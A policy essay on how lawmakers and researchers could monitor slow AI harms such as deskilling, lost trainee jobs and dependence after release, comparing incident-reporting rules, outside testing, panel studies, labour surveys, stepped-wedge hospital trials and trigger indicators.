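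The report would probably never get that far. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. In the accountancy firm, the models worked as intended and caused none of these. California's form also begins with the date, and a developer must file it within 15 days of discovering an incident, but nobody discovers a ten-year decline on a particular day.

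Deskilling might eventually lead to a reportable event, but the cause given in the report could be wrong. If a bridge collapsed and killed someone fifteen years after an engineering office began to rely on AI, the developer would have ten days to report the death once it knew that its model was involved, and would have to analyse the faulty calculation. The report might never mention that the office had once employed engineers who would have caught the mistake. Records on the models that changed the office might also be gone, because the Code requires developers to keep records on a model for only ten years after its release.

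An organisation could test its staff to produce a result it can report. If its engineers caught 18 of 20 planted errors one year and 8 of 20 five years later, the second test would show a clear decline by a specific date. But the organisation would hold that result, and neither law requires it to run the test or tell the developer.

### Should lawmakers widen the definitions?

The case for wider definitions is that companies look hardest for the harms the law names. If labour displacement or deskilling could do as much damage as a large cyberattack, its slowness is a poor reason to leave it out. Developers also hold usage records that governments lack. Under the Code's precautionary principle, signatories should already consider adoption trends when they identify risks.

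*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The report is not about slow harms, but its reasoning offers another argument for using the law to collect evidence on them. Researchers know very little about these harms, and waiting for proof could take a decade.

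Opponents of a broad duty can reply that it is easy to satisfy on paper. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act has already turned systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". A developer told to assess harm to society might write three pages on employment, rate the risk "moderate", call it acceptable and change nothing. With 36 people, the AI Office could hardly prove the rating wrong, and reviewing those pages would leave it less time for the risk of biological weapons.

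Labour and education authorities also have better tools, since they can pay for apprenticeships, change exams and survey employers. California already regulates AI at work separately, and its governor signed more worker protections in September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

A stronger objection is that the EU's rules on systemic risk lead to a decision about whether a company may release a model, which suits a model that helps people build weapons better than it suits job losses. The Commission can even recall a model in extreme cases, as its spokesman stressed in September, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For job losses, a company or an AI regulator would have to decide how many lost trainee posts are acceptable, which is a political question. Recalling one model would not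 bring the posts back either, because firms would switch to another.

The opponents are right that job losses should not decide whether a company may release a model, but that is no reason against requiring developers to share information. A labour ministry has better tools for dealing with job losses, and it can't use them if it doesn't know in which occupations people are handing work to AI.

### What a workable duty would specify

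A workable duty would therefore require developers to measure and disclose specific quantities, instead of assessing broad harms, and leave the response to someone else. A company told to "assess effects on employment" could reply with a general discussion, but it can give a definite answer if the law requires it to report what share of accounting tasks business customers hand over entirely to its models. For public knowledge, the law could require every developer to report its model's wrong answers to a common set of factual questions, so that officials could see which errors the models share.

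The duty would also need a different rule for which companies it covers. Both laws use computing power to identify the most capable models, which suits risks from weapons. Gradual harms depend more on how many people use a model, so the number of users or business customers would be a better threshold.

Lawmakers would have to keep the definitions unchanged for years. If a company changed its method, they would have to make it report both the old and the new figures for a time. They would have to set regular reporting dates, because there may never be an incident that triggers a report. They would also have to choose who receives the data. A statistics office would be a good choice, since it already holds employment records and has confidentiality rules.

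Finally, the law would have to specify what must happen when a figure is bad. For example, if trainee hiring in accountancy fell 10% further than in similar occupations for two years in a row, the labour ministry might have to survey firms and publish its findings within six months. Setting these numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, because officials who can choose a threshold later can always decide that the decline is not yet serious.

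The EU could take a first step without changing the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they list possible risks. If the office published a note on junior hiring or people's unaided skills, each signatory would have to consider it before its next full assessment. In California, lawmakers would have to amend SB 53 or pass a separate law.

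## Proposals for long-term monitoring after release

A law can require developers to report figures, but someone still has to decide whom to measure, how often, and what to compare the results with. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, some much closer to a workable procedure than others.

### Outside testing for six stages of life

In *The Watchtower Imperative* (October 2026), Casey Williams and Jennifer Scurrell, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, argue that developers can't adequately test their own models, for three reasons. Companies want to launch, so they design tests to confirm that a model is ready rather than to find as many faults as possible. Their testers are mostly adult technical staff, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will understand a reply. And companies test at particular moments before release, while a model's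 users and uses keep changing.

Williams and Scurrell want independent testers to divide users into six age groups, from children under 8 to people over 65. For each group, the testers would consider how well people understand what an AI system is, how easily they can stop using it, and whether they are still learning the skill they hand over to it. They would also consider how much damage a person could do by acting on a wrong answer, and how likely the AI is to replace human company.

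The testing has three tiers. Software that imitates each kind of user probes the product continuously. Child psychologists, specialists in ageing and security experts then investigate whatever looks suspicious. Finally, monitors follow real use and compare each age group with its own normal pattern, because a jump in session length might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

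The argument about incentives has good support, since aviation, medicine and accounting all require outside checks for the same reason. The argument about testers' backgrounds rests mainly on individual incidents, such as a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Somebody missed that danger, but outside testers might have missed it too. Williams and Scurrell leave it to future research to measure how much more outside testing would find. They also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, which could partly reflect wider use and better reporting.

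They describe their age-group scheme as a set of hypotheses, including the idea that people who hand over a skill to AI while learning it may never acquire it. They are more cautious about this idea than they need to be, because the Turkish school trial supports it.

The design has two bigger problems with detecting slow harms. Williams and Scurrell want to track what adults can do unaided, but their third tier observes people while they use AI, so it would also need to test them without it. They also want testers to raise the alarm over one severe incident but not over many minor ones, even though slow harms consist mostly of minor events. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend that regulators add up weak signals, which is the better rule.

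### Tracing how a product's parts interact

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) propose examining the whole chain of components in an AI product. They use "cascade" to mean the way one component's output changes what the next one does.

In one example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the combined messages as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about ordinary stress. Each component may have passed its own test. Someone who tests the whole chatbot might notice the unnecessary report but not find its cause, because several companies control the components and none of them sees the full chain.

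An auditor would need access to every component, and would send the same message through the chain with different components changed or switched off. The number of configurations to test grows quickly. A product with 5 components that can each be on or off has 2⁵ = 32 configurations, and one with 10 has 1,024. Neumann and Singh describe research directions, and have not tested a procedure or set a schedule.

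These cascades happen inside a product, often within seconds, so tracing them would not reveal that an engineering office had lost its bridge experts. But long-term studies need the same records. If doctors' unaided skill drops sharply in March, researchers will want to know whether the hospital's supplier changed the model, filter or screen layout in February.

### What drug regulators do after approval

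Drug regulators have dealt with slow and rare harms for decades. A company tests a new drug on perhaps 3,000 people before approval. If the drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) that the trial includes no such case. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects. Analysts then look for a signal, meaning a problem that people report unusually often for one drug. For example, liver damage might appear in 3% of reports about one drug, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. A signal does not prove that the drug caused the problem, so researchers compare the medical records of people who took it with those of similar people who did not. The regulator can then change the warning label, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

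AI researchers have mostly borrowed the first step of monitoring in other fields, which is collecting reports of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events, modeled partly on those for vaccines and aviation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from individual users. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts public social media posts about harm from AI, which can alert researchers sooner than incident databases that rely on news coverage or formal documents.

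These methods should work for harms that people notice, such as a chatbot encouraging a relative's delusions. They will do little to detect harms that people don't notice, such as a trainee accounting job that no firm ever advertised, or a doctor getting worse at spotting tumours without realising it.

The later comparison of medical records would be more useful, but it is harder to copy for AI. A pharmacy records who received which drug, when and at what dose, and the drug stays the same from year to year. Most employers have no such record of their staff's AI use. A drug also acts mainly on the person who takes it, whereas an accountant's use of AI can lead to somebody else losing their job.

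### Following the same people for years

In a panel study, researchers question or test the same people repeatedly, so they can track how each person changes. They can also see the order of events, for example whether people grew lonely before or after they began to confide in a chatbot.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had talked to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and others had used AI as usual. Neither group had reported growing dependence by the end. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered questions about problematic use, such as whether they found their use of AI hard to control.

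Suh and colleagues found that people who had earlier given strong reasons for using AI, whether to escape their problems or to get things done, tended to report more problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and emotional use was the main warning sign. A company that tracks only hours of use might therefore monitor the wrong people. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, so they could not show that it had risen.

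The study was cheap, at $20 per participant for the follow-up, but panels lose participants over time. If this one kept losing people at the same rate, about 39 of the original 149 would be left after five years, and heavy users might be the most likely to drop out.

Governments are better at following the same people for years. In 2027, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will begin interviewing a new group of young people, whom it will interview repeatedly over the years, as it did with earlier generations. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the think tank FAI, proposes asking them whether they use AI for work or study, how often, and what their employer or school thinks of it. The bureau is already designing the questionnaire, so there is little time left to add questions to the first round. The proposed questions cover use and opinions, but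 not ability. A short supervised test without AI, repeated every few years, would let the bureau track lost skills as well as careers.

### AI questions in official labour surveys

FAI also wants to add three questions to the monthly Current Population Survey: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The same people already answer questions about their jobs, hours and pay, so researchers could compare AI users with non-users directly instead of guessing who uses AI from their occupations.

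The sample is small for this purpose. ARI's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) asks for a larger one, noting that the government last expanded it in 2001, to 60,000 households. Payroll tax records would be better for counting jobs, because nearly all employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter. But most states do not collect workers' occupations, so officials can't use the records to distinguish accountants from receptionists, for example. FAI proposes adding occupation and hours. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, says the national version of these records lags by four to six months, which is a short delay when tracking a harm that takes years.

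The US Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI. It surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks, and each business answers every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The bureau draws a new sample after that year, so nobody can use the survey to follow one firm's trainee intake for five years.

The bureau has twice asked whether AI changed a business's total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that last winter 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok finds this reassuring. The result is some evidence against large, sudden job losses, but a firm that cuts 500 jobs counts the same as one that adds a single job.

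Official surveys can be as unstable as company tests. In November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, shows that the share of large firms answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to 30% by February 2026. Because the question changed in between, nobody can tell how much of that rise was real. Since October 2026, following an executive order on the subject, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence". The bureau could limit the damage from such changes by giving half the businesses the old wording for several months.

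### Forty hospitals in four groups

Surveys and panels mostly compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and the two groups may already differ in other ways. An organisation about to adopt a new tool can avoid this problem by introducing it to different groups at different times, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

Suppose 40 hospitals will receive an AI tool that marks possible tumours on scans. Researchers randomly divide the hospitals into four groups of ten. At the start and every six months afterwards, the doctors take a removal test, in which they work without the AI to examine 100 old scans with known tumours, plus some healthy scans so that they can't do well by marking everything. Group A receives the tool right after the first test, group B six months later, then C, then D.

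The table shows invented average scores, with italics for the scores of hospitals still waiting for the tool. I assume that staff shortages lower every hospital's score by one point every six months, and that the tool lowers doctors' unaided skill by another 3 points after six months, 5 after a year, 6 after 18 months and 7 after two years.

| Month | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
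| 0 | *80* | *80* | *80* | *80* |
| 6 | 76 | *79* | *79* | *79* |
| 12 | 73 | 75 | *78* | *78* |
| 18 | 71 | 72 | 74 | *77* |
| 24 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 73 |

By month 18, group A has lost 9 points. Someone studying only those ten hospitals would attribute the whole loss to the tool. But group D has lost 3 points without the tool, so the tool accounts for 9 − 3 = 6 points. The random order matters because, if hospitals could choose when to start, the most eager or best staffed might go first.

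Researchers need to compare each group that receives the tool with hospitals that are still waiting for it. Between months 12 and 18, group C receives the tool and loses 4 points, while group D, which is still waiting, loses 1, so the effect is 3 points. Group A loses 2 points in the same six months because its doctors are still getting worse, so comparing group C with group A would put the effect at only 2 points.

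Group D receives the tool just after the test at month 18, so that test is the last that can compare the other groups with doctors who have not used it. By month 24, the tool has lowered the scores of group A's doctors by 7 points, but they are only 4 points behind group D because group D has now used the tool too. Researchers can correct for this by adding the 3 points that the earlier groups lost after six months of use. This assumes that group D lost as much in six months as they did, which may be false if the supplier has changed the tool. If researchers need a longer comparison, they can start the groups a year apart, but group D would then wait three years, which is harder to justify if the tool saves lives.

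Real scores would be much noisier. If the change in a hospital's score typically varied by 5 points for other reasons, the comparison of groups A and D at month 18 would detect a 6-point loss about three times in four. The first comparison, at month 6, would detect a 3-point loss only about one time in three. Combining all the comparisons would improve the chance of detection.

Researchers should also count how many trainees each hospital appoints, though that count could be misleading if group D appointed trainees whom group A had turned away.

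### Figures that trigger a response

A trigger indicator is a measure with a limit fixed in advance, and someone must act once the limit is crossed. In the hospital trial, the limit might be a 5-point gap in unaided scores between hospitals with the tool and those still waiting for it. If the gap reached that size, every doctor with the tool would have to work one day a fortnight without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) calls such practice "fire drills" and uses a theoretical model to suggest that a modest amount could preserve a lot of skill.

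According to *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), no framework for governing AI sets a numerical limit on total job losses or requires anyone to monitor economy-wide figures such as real wages. Anthropic has proposed tiers of American labour policy, with stronger measures for greater disruption, but this approach also needs agreed limits.

A limit can produce false alarms. Suppose a labour ministry checks 20 occupations every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck. The ministry would get about four false alarms a year. If an occupation had to cross the limit in two quarters running, the chance would fall to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about one false alarm every five years across all 20. This costs only three months' delay. (A bad quarter often follows another, so the real improvement would be smaller.)

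Officials can also choose the wrong harms to count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) warns that limits of this kind suit deaths and property damage better than diffuse, cumulative harms. The method in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It classes each type of harm as rare, spreading quickly, or widespread and uncontrolled, and tightens oversight when the classification changes. But it relies on incident reports, so a harm that nobody reports would stay classed as rare.

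### Models that change every few weeks

In an 18-month hospital trial, the supplier might replace the model ten times. One solution is to keep the same model throughout. Hospitals can sometimes insist on this, but their patients then go without improvements, and the results apply to a product that is no longer sold.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest predicting the effect of a new model from its benchmark scores. They are concerned with how much a model helps people do deliberate harm, and they propose a formula of the form

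U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. They would run new trials with people only as spot checks or when the prediction looked dangerous. The same could work for lost skills, with the result of a removal test in place of U. But estimating weights for five benchmarks would take trials of many more than five models, and researchers have hardly begun to collect them.

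It is better to study how people work with AI, while keeping the dated record of changes to the AI that any long study needs. Doctors' skill probably depends more on whether they still examine a scan before looking at the AI's marks than on which version made the marks. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly want companies to state which configuration they tested, including its memory settings, and how long they followed its users.

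### The shortage of people without AI

More than a billion people already use AI. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

People who use little or no AI at work are easier to find. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most American occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI for their jobs. But non-users are not a random group, and may be older or more sceptical than their colleagues.

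Researchers can randomly encourage people to use AI instead of assigning them to use it. Suppose they offer free training and subscriptions to a randomly chosen half of a large group of accountants, and this raises the share using AI from 40% to 60%. A year later, that half scores an average of 1 point lower than the other half on a removal test. If the offer affected scores only by getting more people to use AI, the whole difference comes from the extra 20% who started using it, so AI use lowered their scores by an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points. The method needs a large sample because the offer doesn't change whether most people use AI.

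Another option is to compare ways of using AI, for example by having it give some students hints and others answers. Neither method works for harms that reach everyone, such as an error that spreads through a country's newspapers. For those, researchers need measurements from before the change. They can no longer collect a baseline from before ChatGPT, but one from 2027 would still be valuable in 2035.

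### Money and the power to act

The hospital trial would not be very expensive. If 20 doctors in each hospital took five two-hour tests, they would spend 8,000 hours in total, which would cost $800,000 at $100 an hour. Designing the tests and analysing the results might double or triple that. The hospitals have a reason to pay part of it, but no single hospital benefits from learning how AI affects the whole profession.

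A law could make developers pay for long-term monitoring without letting them choose the researchers. Each developer could pay a levy in proportion to its number of users, and a public body could award the money as grants. American law has a partial precedent, since the Food and Drug Administration can order the maker of a medical device to collect data after the device goes on sale. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, notes that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

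Li and colleagues would match the evidence required to the product's role, in response to the objection that long studies would delay useful products. A company selling a permanent personal adviser would have to study its long-term users, while one selling a tool for a single narrow task would not. The researchers also warn that monitoring must not become an excuse for surveillance, since a company can detect some harmful patterns only by keeping sensitive conversations. Removal tests have an advantage here because they require no transcripts.

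Whoever receives the monitoring results must be able to act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) argues that regulators need the power to block models that appear unsafe. For slow harms, smaller powers would be used more often, such as a hospital regulator's power to require clinicians to practise without AI. Labour and education ministries have similar powers, and all of these bodies could act without first proving which company's model was responsible.

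### The designs compared

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence for monitoring after release: where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Developers hold much of the evidence on products and use, but little on harm. The delays in the table are rough estimates of the time from when a harm begins to when monitoring produces a usable result.

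| Design | Harms it could detect | Delay | Data needed from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing by age group | Bad treatment of children or older people; growing dependence | Days for simulated users, months for real ones | Access to models; usage records by age group |
| Tracing a product's components | Faults that arise between components; causes of a sudden change | Days to weeks | Version histories, logs and access to each component |
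| Reports from users | Harms that people notice and connect with AI | Weeks to months | Number of users; the version each person used |
| Staggered introduction with removal tests | Loss of skill in workplaces; fewer trainee posts | 6 to 18 months | Dates of every update; ideally a fixed version |
| Panels | Dependence, stalled careers, and lost skills or false beliefs if researchers test for them | 1 to 10 years | None, though usage records shared with consent would help |
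| Labour surveys and payroll tax records | Job losses and lower pay, by occupation | 1 to 6 months to publish, often years for a clear trend | None, though figures on use by occupation would help |
| Trigger indicators | Only harms that the chosen figures measure | Two reporting periods after the limit is crossed | Depends on the figure |
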